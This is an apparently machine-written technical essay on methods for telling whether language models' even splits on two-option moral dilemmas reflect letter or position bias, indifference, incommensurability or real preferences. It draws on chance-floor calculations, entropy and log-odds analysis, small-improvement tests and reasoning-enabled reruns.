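The *GYROval* repeats added even less information than you would expect from their number, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. At that setting a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so the same prompt nearly always gets the same answer. The typical model gave the same answer on about 99.5% of runs.

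A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that such a sample is worth:

effective sample = total answers / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of repeats per item and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same item, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 225 items, 30 repeats and the median ρ of 0.985, the 6,750 answers provide about as much information as 228 independent answers, or roughly one per item.

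Temperature zero can also create a letter lock. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.55 in both orders. At temperature 1, it would give about 11 A's in 20 draws in each order, which shows a weak pull toward A. At temperature zero, it would give A all 20 times in each order and look completely locked.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured a similar effect in models that compare pairs of answers. They calculated how much of the probability that two judgments disagree came from random variation between calls, prompt wording and answer order. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced the part due to random variation from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised the part due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054. The lower temperature also produced more ties when they pooled the model's votes equally over both answer orders.

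For the letter test, researchers should sample answers at a temperature that lets them vary. Researchers can't set the temperature on some models, such as Opus 4.8.

### How many items look locked by chance

A respondent that tosses a coin will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders. Won and colleagues calculated how often this happens with 20 draws per order. The chance of an exact 10–10 split is

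C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ = 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 draws out of 20. The remaining 0.824 divides equally between a majority of A's and a majority of B's, so each has a probability of 0.412. The chance of the same majority letter in both orders is therefore

0.412² + 0.412² = 2 × 0.412² = 0.339

A respondent that answers 18 dilemmas by tossing a coin should appear locked on about six of them, give or take two. A researcher should compare the number of locked items with this *chance floor* rather than with zero.

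DeepSeek's model was locked on all 18 dilemmas, which a random chooser would manage about once in 280 million attempts. Opus was locked on 11 and Sonnet on nine. A random chooser would reach 11 or more about 1.7% of the time, and nine or more about 12% of the time. Won and colleagues therefore treat the locks of DeepSeek and Opus as established and Sonnet's as undetermined. Sonnet may still have locks that this test can't detect.

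The floor is a demanding standard because a respondent with a real leaning and no letter bias would look locked less often than one that answered by coin flip. For example, a respondent that leaned 60 to 40 toward fairness would give the same majority letter before and after the labels are swapped on about 19% of dilemmas, or three or four out of 18.

But the floor depends on the design. If a researcher broke 10–10 ties with another coin toss, the floor would be 0.50, and nine locked dilemmas would be the number expected by chance. Without that tie-break, more draws still raise the floor, to about 0.42 with 100 draws per order, because exact ties become rarer. So collecting more draws doesn't help distinguish a lock from a coin toss if the researcher keeps only the majority letter.

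With a single draw per order, the floor is also 0.50. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs, once in each order. Without the option of a tie, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same place both times in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. GPT-OSS-120b's rate is far below the floor, so its choices often followed the content. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate is close to what random choice would produce, so the rate alone can't show whether the model favored one place or chose at random.

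### Counting every letter

A majority vote discards most of the evidence. A model that answers A in 11 of 20 draws in both orders counts as locked, just like one that answers A in all 20 draws in both. Yet a fair coin could easily produce the first model's 22 A's in 40 draws and would almost never produce the second model's 40.

A better test counts how often the model answers A and B across both orders. A model with no bias toward a letter or position should answer A on about half of all draws, whatever its preference between the options. For example, a model that always chooses mercy gives 20 B's when mercy is option B and 20 A's when mercy is option A. A clearly uneven split between A and B is evidence of a letter or position bias.

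With 40 draws, a fair coin gives between 14 and 26 A's about 96% of the time. A researcher who tests 18 dilemmas and flags every count outside that range should expect an occasional false alarm. Requiring the same letter in at least 30 draws keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 18 below 5%. Models with a leaning need no correction, because a leaning makes the number of A's vary less than it would with coin tosses.

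The full count also detects biases that a majority vote misses. Suppose a model answers A 20 times in one order and 9 times in the other. The majority letter has changed, so the dilemma doesn't count as locked. But 29 of the 40 answers are A, and 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

A researcher can then report two numbers for each item. As before, let *a* be the share of A answers when v1 is option A, and *b* the share of A answers when v1 is option B.

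- letter pull = a + b − 1
- content effect = a − b

The letter pull and the content effect both run from −1 to 1. They correspond to the bias and the stance, respectively, that Huang calculates from opposite questions. A model that always picks the same letter has a letter pull of −1 or 1 and a content effect of 0.

Won and colleagues suggest this kind of exact test as an improvement on their majority vote. It could show whether Sonnet's nine dilemmas are locks. Getting the same letter 35 or more times in each would be strong evidence that they are, while 22 or 23 times would look like chance.

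### Splitting the entropy

An older method makes the same distinction using entropy, the measure that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied to survey answers. For two options, entropy runs from 0 bits (a unanimous answer) to 1 bit (an even split). Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* to analyse 28 models' answers to a survey called MoralChoice.

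The survey has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. Each scenario appeared in six forms, which came from three question types, each with the two actions in both orders. The model had to pick A or B, repeat its preferred action word for word, or answer yes or no when asked if it preferred one action over the other. The researchers sampled each form five times for the clear scenarios and ten times for the ambiguous ones, at a temperature of 1.

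Pooling the answers over all forms gives a total entropy, which is the sum of two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_z) + average of KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here p_z is the distribution of choices between the two actions in form z, and p̄ is the average of those distributions over all forms. The first part is the average entropy within a form, or how unpredictable the model is when the question stays the same. The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each form's distribution and p̄. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so this part is 0 if the form makes no difference.

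For the leave request in two option orders, the calculation gives the following results.

| Respondent | Within each order | Between orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always answers B | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two firm perspectives, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always chooses mercy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers B on 90% of draws when B is mercy, 60% when B is fairness | 0.72 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.93 bits |

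The random chooser picks each option half the time in both orders, so all of its entropy is within orders. The locked respondent always picks mercy in one order and fairness in the other, so all of its entropy is between orders. The last respondent leans toward label B and also toward mercy. Its total entropy is close to that of an undecided respondent, although it chooses mercy 65% of the time.

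Scherrer and colleagues found models of both kinds even on the clear scenarios. Three small OpenAI models, including text-ada-001, were fairly certain within each question form, but their total entropy was high because their answers changed between forms. The researchers read the replies and traced the changes to the order of the actions and to differences between the three question styles. Several small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain within each form. From total entropy alone, a reader might have concluded that both groups were unsure about clear choices, such as whether to run over a pedestrian.

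In a later summary, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) noted that a model that always chose the first option would have high certainty and low consistency. They called such results hard to interpret.

A researcher who uses the split to test for letter locks should calculate it over the two option orders of a single question style. The divergence across all six forms would mix the effects of order and wording.

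Small samples also inflate the divergence, because even a model that ignores the form will give slightly different counts in each form. For a random chooser, the inflation averages about 0.02 bits with two orders of 20 draws and about 0.06 bits with six forms of ten. Feng and colleagues showed the same problem in their own measure by sending Qwen identical prompts under different hidden names, so that the true effect of the prompt was zero. With two calls per combination of prompt and order, the usual estimate was 0.041. They remove this inflation by comparing only separate calls, which brought the estimate to −0.005.

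### What token probabilities add

Even if all 40 answers are the same letter, the options may still have had an effect. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) before it produces one, and some services report those probabilities. They can reveal a preference too weak to overcome the letter bias in any of the sampled answers.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.999 when fairness is option A, and 0.97 when mercy is option A. With 20 draws in each order, all 40 would be A about 53% of the time. The choice rate for fairness, averaged over the two orders, is (0.999 + 0.03) / 2, or about 0.51. Getting A on every draw and an average near one half would both suggest that the model has no preference between fairness and mercy.

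Log-odds give a different result. The log-odds of a probability P are ln[P / (1 − P)], which is 0 when P is 0.5 and grows without limit as P approaches 1.

- fairness is A: ln(0.999 / 0.001) = 6.91
- mercy is A: ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48

If the pull toward A adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, while the preference for fairness adds to them in one order and subtracts from them in the other, simple arithmetic separates the two:

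- letter pull = (6.91 + 3.48) / 2 = 5.19
- preference for fairness = (6.91 − 3.48) / 2 = 1.72

The logistic function converts 1.72 back into a probability of about 0.85. Without its pull toward A, the model should choose fairness about 85% of the time. Detecting the same difference from sampled letters would usually take close to 300 draws in each order.

*DIAL* (2026) builds on Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model of paired comparisons, which gives every item a score and adds a constant for whichever item comes first. *DIAL* fits both, then calculates preferences from the scores alone. *OSCAR* (2026) gives an example in which a judge's true sensitivity to quality is 1. If the formula omits position, the estimated sensitivity falls to 0.08 as the position effect grows from 0 to 4. With position included, the estimate stays at 1. Leaving out a strong position bias can therefore make a model that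 responds to quality look as though it hardly does.

But the bias may not add the same amount in every order. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tests this assumption on text-classification tasks with more than two options. It moves every option through every position and averages the log-probabilities, which would exactly cancel a purely additive bias. Reversing the list should then have changed no answers, but it changed 13.8% of them in one task and 18.3% in another. This check is impossible with two options, because there are only two orders and the average already uses both. The 85% in the example is therefore an estimate that depends on the formula.

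The estimate is also sensitive to tiny errors in the probabilities. If the first probability were 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the estimated preference would rise from 85% to 95%. If a service rounded 0.999 to two decimal places, it would report 1.00, and the log-odds would be infinite.

Researchers can't do the calculation for many leading models. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that Anthropic provides no token probabilities, so the method won't work on Opus's locked dilemmas. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI gives probabilities for at most the five most probable tokens, and none when the model reasons before answering. Luna's probabilities also tend to be extreme. When it judged which of two political parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

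### Is it the letter or the place?

The usual swap keeps the label A at the top, so a constant answer of B could be due to either the letter or its second position. To separate these explanations, a researcher also has to print the labels in reverse order, with B first. This makes four versions of the leave request.

| First on the page | Second on the page | Drawn to the letter B | Drawn to second place | Prefers mercy |
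|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fairness | B: mercy | B | B | B |
| A: mercy | B: fairness | B | B | A |
| B: fairness | A: mercy | B | A | A |
| B: mercy | A: fairness | B | A | B |

The model drawn to the letter and the one drawn to the place give the same answers in the first two rows and different answers in the last two. Forty draws would allow ten per version. The share of B answers across all four versions then measures the pull toward the letter, and the share of answers that pick the option listed second measures the pull toward the place. Each share is 0.50 without such a pull, even if the model strongly prefers mercy.

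Another method is to replace the labels, for example with 1 and 2, as Huang did. This should remove a bias toward the letter B but not a bias toward whichever option is listed second.

The evidence is mixed on whether an option's label or its position has the stronger pull. *GYROval* describes a 2024 experiment in which removing the labels cut a measure of GPT-3.5's bias from 5.5 to 1.0, while moving the labels made little difference. This suggests that the label mattered more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found nearly the opposite with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to guess the answers to Ukrainian legal exam questions from four options without seeing the questions. The model picked the first option 9 to 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. How often it picked the last option did vary with the labels, from 31% with digits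 to 48% with Cyrillic letters. Researchers should therefore test both label and position in each model.

The same experiment shows that a strong place bias doesn't rule out attention to the content. The researchers moved the correct answer through all four places, and Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% when it came first to 65% when it came last. If Sonnet's choices had been independent of the text, its accuracy for each place would have equaled the share of guesses it gave to that place, and the four accuracies would have added up to 100%. They added up to 143%, so the text of the options also influenced its guesses.

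### What the letters leave open

When a model's letter changes to follow the content, the researcher still doesn't know which part of the content the model responded to. In *GYROval*, the second option was on average about six characters longer than the first and contained more hedging words. A model with a slight preference for longer or more cautious sentences would keep choosing such options wherever they appeared, and its answers could look like a commitment to secular values. Won and colleagues reduce this risk by matching their options in length and framing.

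When the chosen letter doesn't follow the content, the cause is harder to establish. In JEV's results, order mattered mostly in close calls. Among pairs where JEV gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.50 (possible because it could also call a tie), reversing the order changed the winner 37% of the time. Among the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95, no winner changed. Either a tie-breaking habit or a constant pull toward one position would produce this pattern.

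As long as the options stay the same, none of these measures can distinguish a model that breaks every tie with B from one that answers B regardless of what the options are. Both have 0 bits of entropy within each order and 1 bit between orders. Their token probabilities can be identical, with no difference in log-odds between the orders, and both will keep answering B when the labels swap places on the page.

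## Does a change in the options change the answer?

A model that always answers B may still value the options equally. To find out, a researcher has to keep the question the same, make one option better or worse, and see whether the answer changes.

In the leave example, x is approving the request and y is turning it down. In a slightly better version of x, called x+, a coworker who wants extra hours will cover the first morning. In a much better version, x++, the three people whose requests the team leader turned down have all asked for an exception. The researcher has the model choose between x+ and the unchanged y, and between x++ and the unchanged y, in both option orders. The researcher also has it choose between x+ and x, to check that it treats the small improvement as an improvement.

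| Reason for the even split | x+ against x | x+ against y | x++ against y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Chooses x+ | Chooses x+ | Chooses x++ |
| Incommensurability | Chooses x+ | Still undecided | Chooses x++ |
| Opposing firm orderings | Chooses x+ | Still split | Chooses x++ |
| Strong letter bias, weak stance | Same letter in both orders | Same letter in both orders | Chooses x++ |
| Non-engagement | Ignores the difference | Ignores the difference | Ignores the difference |

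The car example was a coarse version of this test.

The researcher should also improve y while leaving x alone. A model that slightly favoured approval from the start would choose x+ over y, whereas an indifferent model should choose whichever option was slightly improved. The extra clause also makes one option longer, and some models may prefer longer options. Adding an irrelevant clause of the same length to the other option reduces that risk.

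### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers and economists developed this reasoning for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz applied it to the value of careers in 1986, using the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) named it the small-improvement argument and set out its steps.

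Chang's main case has the same form as Raz's and compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy. A $1,000 raise makes the legal career better than it was, but it doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equal, the raise would have made the legal one better.

A critic can reply that one career is better and we just can't tell which. Chang answers with the example of choosing between coffee and jasmine tea. Someone may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. This person doesn't seem to be missing any information, since the question is only how the drinks taste to them. Chang's answer is less helpful for a language model, because a model's reports about its own preferences are also outputs that need testing.

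Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. It starts with a legal career that pays enough to be better than the philosophical one, then lowers the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is worse. If a one-dollar difference can never turn a worse career into a better one, the legal career must be neither better nor worse at some salary in between. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn a worse career into a better one.

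The argument resembles the old puzzle in which no single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, so critics suspect that it works only because "better" is vague. Chang rejects this and concludes that such careers are still comparable, through a fourth relation, being "on a par".

Chang accepts that people can miss very small differences, such as one extra grain of sugar. A model might likewise keep its answer because it didn't detect the improvement. Asking it to compare x+ with x helps check for this.

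### Can choices reveal indecision?

Economists have often assumed that a person's choices must reveal complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) dispute this and argue that choices can sometimes show whether someone is indifferent or unable to rank the options. They therefore relax a standard rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose you would accept x when y is available. In one common form, the rule requires that you also accept x whenever it is available and you would accept y.

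Chang's career example shows how an undecided person breaks the rule. Offered law or philosophy, this person would accept either. If law with an extra $1,000 is added to the options, the person would still accept philosophy, and would also accept the better-paid legal career, but would no longer accept the original one. An indifferent person would accept only the better-paid legal career, and so would obey the rule.

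If someone is indifferent between two options, anything they prefer to one they should also prefer to the other. This suggests a measurement for language models. Let x+ be an improved version of x. If a model values x and y equally, and its choices are equally noisy in both comparisons, it should choose x+ over y as often as it chooses x+ over x.

Pairs are safer than longer lists for this purpose. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was plainly worse than the original two. This changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other in all 12 models they tested. A model's choices from three careers could therefore break the rule for reasons unrelated to indecision.

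An indifferent chooser might also always pick the same option, which would look like a preference. Leonard Savage suggested detecting this by slightly changing the money attached to each option, and Danan (2006) develops the idea in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*. Danan proves that choices then determine preferences if preferences are continuous, a better alternative always exists nearby, and the chooser always takes a strictly preferred option. A model with a strong letter bias violates the last condition because it sometimes gives the letter of the option it likes less.

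Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that studies of language models inspired by economics assume the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so incommensurability can't appear in their results. The criticism also applies to the utility scale of Mazeika and colleagues, which treats a persistent even split as a tie. Wang also holds that incommensurability is a matter of conceptual and normative reflection, so behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty.

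This conflicts with Eliaz and Ok, but noisy choices lend some support to Wang's objection. Suppose that x and y are exactly equal in value, that x+ is better by 0.1, and that each option's value has a variance of 1. By the Thurstonian formula, a language model would choose x+ over y only 53% of the time, and a researcher would need about 1,200 draws to distinguish that from an even split. The same model might choose x+ over x nearly every time, because the two differ in only one clause. With 40 draws per pair, this indifferent model would look like one for which the options are incommensurable.

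Improving one option in smaller steps helps distinguish indifference from incommensurability. A noisy but indifferent model should choose the improved option slightly more often at each step, while a model that finds the options incommensurable should choose it no more often at first and then more often. Telling these patterns apart takes many samples.

Choices may also fail to distinguish incommensurability from opposing orderings, though on one account the two differ little. Wang draws on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which options are incommensurable when it is permissible to rank them either way. Suppose that one acceptable weighting puts approval two points ahead and another puts it two points behind. Improving approval by one point changes neither ranking, but improving it by three points puts it ahead on both. Wang proposes building AI agents that contain several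 such weightings and treat a choice as hard when the weightings disagree. A model that followed one weighting at random on each draw would produce the even splits that Chawla and colleagues attribute to several firm orderings.

### When the letter bias is strong

A model with a strong letter bias also does not respond to small improvements, but for a different reason. Suppose that, in the units of Huang's fitted curve, the model leans toward approval by 0.1 and its pull toward B outweighs any leaning smaller than 0.4. An improvement of 0.1 raises the leaning to 0.2, so the model still answers B in both orders. The answer follows the content only if the improvement exceeds 0.3.

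In this case, the model should also answer B in both orders when choosing between x+ and x, because they differ by only 0.1. But a model that finds x and y incommensurable should have no trouble choosing x+ over x. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a small difference may matter more when the options are otherwise identical.

The researcher can also change the labels. Huang found that Opus 5's bias toward B nearly vanished when the labels were digits. If small improvements to an option start to change the answer after relabelling, the letter bias was hiding their effect. Incommensurability depends on the options themselves, so relabelling should not affect it. Where a service reports token probabilities, the researcher can also check whether each improvement moves the log-odds slightly. Under a fixed letter bias it should, even while the most probable letter stays the same.

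### Close options and plainly worse ones

Buchanan and Foster tested how the size of the difference between the options matters. They asked seven openly downloadable models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In one pair, the first investment had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second had an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They showed each pair in both orders, recorded the model's internal scores for the letters A and B, and counted how often the higher-scoring letter stayed the same when the order was reversed.

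They used three types of investment pairs, with 180 pairs of each type per model. In the first type, one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the investment with the higher return also had the higher risk. In the third, the two investments had equal value according to a formula fitted to the model's choices.

| Type of pair | Same letter in both orders | Range across models | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
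|---|---|---|---|
| One plainly better | 0% (0 of 1,260) | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return, higher risk | 14.0% | 4 to 20% | 4.2 |
| Equal estimated value | 42.0% | 27 to 59% | 1.8 |

The researchers calculated the strength of preference after removing the effect of position. The models always chose the better investment when there was one, so they clearly read the numbers. Non-engagement with the whole task can't explain why they repeatedly chose the same letter, but a tie-breaking habit or a general letter bias still could.

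The models often still had a considerable preference between two investments that the formula scored as equal in value. A log-odds of 1.8 corresponds to choosing one option about 86% of the time. These remaining preferences may be why the letter followed the content in more than half of the equal-value pairs.

The letter bias also varied between sets of questions. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option by an average of 0.30 log-odds on the pairs that the researchers selected to estimate risk preferences, but favored the second by 0.97 on randomly selected pairs. A correction based on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

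The study also varied investments from worse to better than a reference option, and every model's preference switched somewhere along the way. This doesn't rule out incommensurability, because the researchers had a single number for each pair after correcting for position. A number that starts negative and ends positive will appear to cross zero at some point, even if the model has no ranking over a wide middle range.

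### Moving one option by steps

Most value questions, unlike those about investments, have no numbers attached. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. The steps vary a quality rather than a number, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the steps, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

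Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, ten times in each order and at temperature zero. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one fixed statement as the outcome improved. The researchers counted the curves that never fell and tested whether each curve had a statistically reliable trend. They also asked the models to compare the steps of a ladder with one another.

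| Model, reasoning off | Better step chosen in direct comparisons | Curves that never fell | Curves with a reliable trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues' main measure of coherence is the share of curves that never fell. This measure has a serious weakness for the present dispute, because a flat curve never falls. A model that answered B to everything would score 0.50 at every step and pass on all 3,000 curves. Such a model can be identified from the trend column, because none of its curves would have a reliable trend. Opus 4.6 has one of the highest scores on the main measure and the lowest share of reliable trends in the table. At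 least 12.5% of its curves never fell and had no reliable trend, so those curves must have been flat or nearly flat.

A flat curve can reflect a firm preference rather than a letter lock. If the fixed statement is far better than all seven steps, the model should reject every step and the curve should stay at 0. Ajayi and colleagues report that choice rates were mostly near 0 or 1, which suggests that firm preferences explain most of the flat curves. A curve that stays near 0.50 is a better sign of a lock, because at temperature zero that rate usually means the model gave the same letter in both orders.

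The direct comparisons count against a strong letter bias on these items. They used both orders, so a model that always chose the same letter would have scored 50%. Only six of the 21 pairs of steps in each ladder are neighbours, but even if all of Opus's errors fell on those pairs, it would still have chosen the better step in about 96% of comparisons between neighbours. The models could therefore recognise nearly all of the small improvements, including many that didn't increase their preference over a fixed outside statement. Incommensurability could explain why they recognised an improvement without this preference increasing, but so could noise or an outside statement that was far better or far worse than the steps.

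Many curves also fell at some point, meaning that improving an outcome made the model less likely to choose it. None of the conditions in the prediction table explains this. The researchers suggest that models react to the wording of each comparison. Their measure is also strict, since a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure.

With reasoning off, curves were least orderly on personal freedom (average 38%, three ladders) and religion (40%, one ladder), and most orderly on life and species (68%, four ladders). Ajayi and colleagues connect the low scores to moral disagreement in the training data, but the evidence for this is thin because each category has so few ladders.

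### Control items

Survey researchers often include questions with an obvious answer to identify people who aren't reading. A researcher can add similar items to a test of a language model, in the same format as the real dilemmas.

One way to change the options is to make one plainly worse. For example, one option might be to approve the leave, and the other to approve it but tell the colleague too late for the hospital visit. A model that follows the content should choose the better option in both orders. A reasonable standard is at least 30 of 40 draws, which random choice would reach about once in 900 attempts. If the model instead chooses the same letter in both orders, that is strong evidence that the content isn't determining its answer, since it's no longer plausible that the options are tied.

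In the nonsense-option test, the researcher replaces one option with a meaningless string of ordinary words of the same length as the original. If the model gives the same letter wherever the nonsense option appears, its answer doesn't depend even on whether an option makes sense. Avoiding the nonsense option is less informative, because a model could reject it for its strange wording without comparing any values.

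When the two options are identical, a tie is certain, so any uneven split between the letters must come from the labels or positions. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models 170 pairs of identical investments. Nine of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put more than 95% of their choices or probability on one letter in the average pair. Llama 3.1 8B was the most balanced, at about 58%. The indifference view is therefore right that models often respond to a real tie with a constant letter.

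A model can also choose the same letter every time when the options differ, so the reverse doesn't follow. But we can test whether tie-breaking explains a particular model's answers by giving it identical options. If a model answers B throughout a set of dilemmas but splits evenly between A and B when the options are identical, a general habit of breaking ties with B can't explain its answers to the dilemmas.

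Passing the easy items doesn't show that a model engages with the hard ones. Buchanan and Foster's models passed every plainly unequal pair but often repeated a letter on close pairs. An overall pass mark would hide this difference.

Good results on factual questions have the same limitation. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moved the correct answer among four positions and compared models' accuracy. The two largest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, were much more stable than smaller ones. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same series as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was locked on all 18 of Won and colleagues' dilemmas. The two DeepSeek models differ in size, but the tasks also differ, and a question with a correct answer gives a capable model a strong reason to prefer one option.

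In a more informative control, the researcher makes one option in the locked dilemma gradually worse, keeps the rest of the text fixed, and records when the model's choice of letter starts to depend on the content. In the leave example, the father could first be in hospital, then have a routine appointment, and then not be ill at all. If the model still answers B in both orders when the colleague has no reason for the late request, a close balance between fairness and mercy no longer plausibly explains its answers. If the letter changes as soon as the hospital stay becomes an appointment, the content was probably close to deciding the original answer.

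## What happens when the model may reason, decline or call it a tie?

The tests so far have required the model to answer with only a single letter. It could not weigh the options before answering, refuse to choose or say that the options are equal. Lifting these restrictions gives researchers new evidence about an even split, but it can also change the answer they wanted to explain.

### What more information should do

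In *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995) and *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), the political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm used information to distinguish undecided people who are merely uncertain from those whose values conflict. Learning more about an issue should make uncertain people's answers steadier, but people with conflicting values should answer as variably as before, or more so, because the information adds reasons on both sides.

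Their statistical model gives each respondent a leaning and a spread. In simplified form,

P(yes) = Φ(leaning / spread)

ln(spread) = c × information + d × value conflict

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the Thurstonian formula. With a leaning of 0.5, a spread of 1 gives "yes" 69% of the time. A spread of 2 brings that down to 60%, and a spread of 0.5 raises it to 84%. If *c* is negative, better-informed people vary less, which points to uncertainty. If *c* is zero or positive while *d* is positive, the variation looks like ambivalence. Alvarez and Brehm concluded that Americans were ambivalent about abortion, but that their inconsistent answers on racial policy came mostly from uncertainty.

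They had to estimate the spread by comparing different people. A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times, with and without reasoning, and observe the spread directly. Reasoning here means text, often hidden from users, that the model writes before its answer. It gives the model more considerations on which to base the final letter, but no outside facts.

If the logic carries over, letting the model reason should make an even split lopsided if it came from uncertainty, but not if it came from ambivalence. With ambivalence, some draws should still reach fairness and others mercy, and each answer might look firm on its own. A letter lock that hides a leaning should disappear, and the choice rate should move toward that leaning, but a lock that only breaks ties may stay.

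Researchers therefore need both the number of locked dilemmas and the concentration index, because a model that stopped repeating the same letter and began to answer at random would have fewer locked dilemmas but still a low index.

### Measuring the same models again

Won and colleagues questioned several of their models again under conditions that left more room for reasoning. They had originally questioned Anthropic's models through a subscription client, a command-line program that adds its own system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question). They then used the company's raw programming interface, which adds no such prompt, and finally the same interface with reasoning enabled. They again collected 40 answers per dilemma in each condition.

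| Model | Original client: index, locks | Raw interface: index, locks | Reasoning enabled: index, locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34, 11 | 0.66, 7 | 0.64, 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48, 9 | 0.79, 5 | 0.67, 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77, 1 | 0.85, 2 | 0.76, 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06, 18 | – | 0.63, 4 |

With reasoning enabled, Opus and DeepSeek's model each had four locked dilemmas left. That is below the chance floor of about six, so it isn't evidence of a lock across the set, although individual dilemmas could still be locked.

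DeepSeek improved the most, but two things changed at once, and either could have contributed. The model returns an empty reply when it has no budget for reasoning, so Won and colleagues could not take an intermediate measurement. The original client was also a different program with a tight budget.

For Opus, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the client changed, before reasoning was turned on, and then stayed about the same. Won and colleagues point this out and do not credit reasoning with the rise. Yet later in the same paper they write that the client had suppressed Opus's reasoning into a partial lock. Their own comparison does not support this, since reasoning was off both before and after the client changed.

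The system prompt is a more likely cause. When Won and colleagues added a typical prompt for AI agents to the raw interface, Opus's choice rates moved by an average of 0.17 and Sonnet's by 0.13. But the added prompt did not bring Opus's answers any closer to those it gave through the subscription client, whose own prompt is proprietary. The cause of the locks in that client remains unknown.

Opus also scored below Haiku in all three conditions, even when it had few locks, so it does seem less decided than the smaller model on these dilemmas.

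### Did the model actually reason?

Allowing a model to reason often has little effect when the question asks for one letter. With reasoning enabled at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 127 of 720 draws, or 17.6%. It never reasoned on nine of the 18 dilemmas. To credit reasoning with the fall from seven locks to four, a researcher would have to show that the locks disappeared on dilemmas where Opus had reasoned.

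Sonnet 5 reasoned on 83% of its draws and Haiku on all of them, so they offer a better test. Both were less decided than through the raw interface. Sonnet's index fell by 0.12 and Haiku's by 0.09, more than random variation between draws would usually produce. Alvarez and Brehm's logic predicts this drop for an ambivalent respondent. The drop could also occur because a longer text gives random differences in wording more chances to change the conclusion.

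Won and colleagues also tested whether more effort would help by putting English versions of the dilemmas to Claude Opus 5, a later model, at five effort settings. The share of draws with reasoning rose from zero to 21.8%, while the index stayed between 0.925 and 0.961 and the model never had more than one lock. They take this as evidence, for this one model and setup, that a shortage of reasoning does not explain the locks.

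The test was unlikely to show that, because Opus 5 had only one lock at the lowest setting and an index close to the maximum, so reasoning could barely improve its results. The sweep does show that a recent model can follow the content on nearly every dilemma without reasoning.

The language of the prompt also affected how often the models reasoned. At the same settings, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 78% of the English prompts and 21% of the Korean ones. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, reasoning on 68% of draws in a Korean batch that explicitly requested reasoning. In that batch it was locked on three dilemmas.

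Huang found the same gap between requested and actual reasoning on yes/no questions and in other formats. At a low effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not reason on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 did not reason on 99.1%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens.

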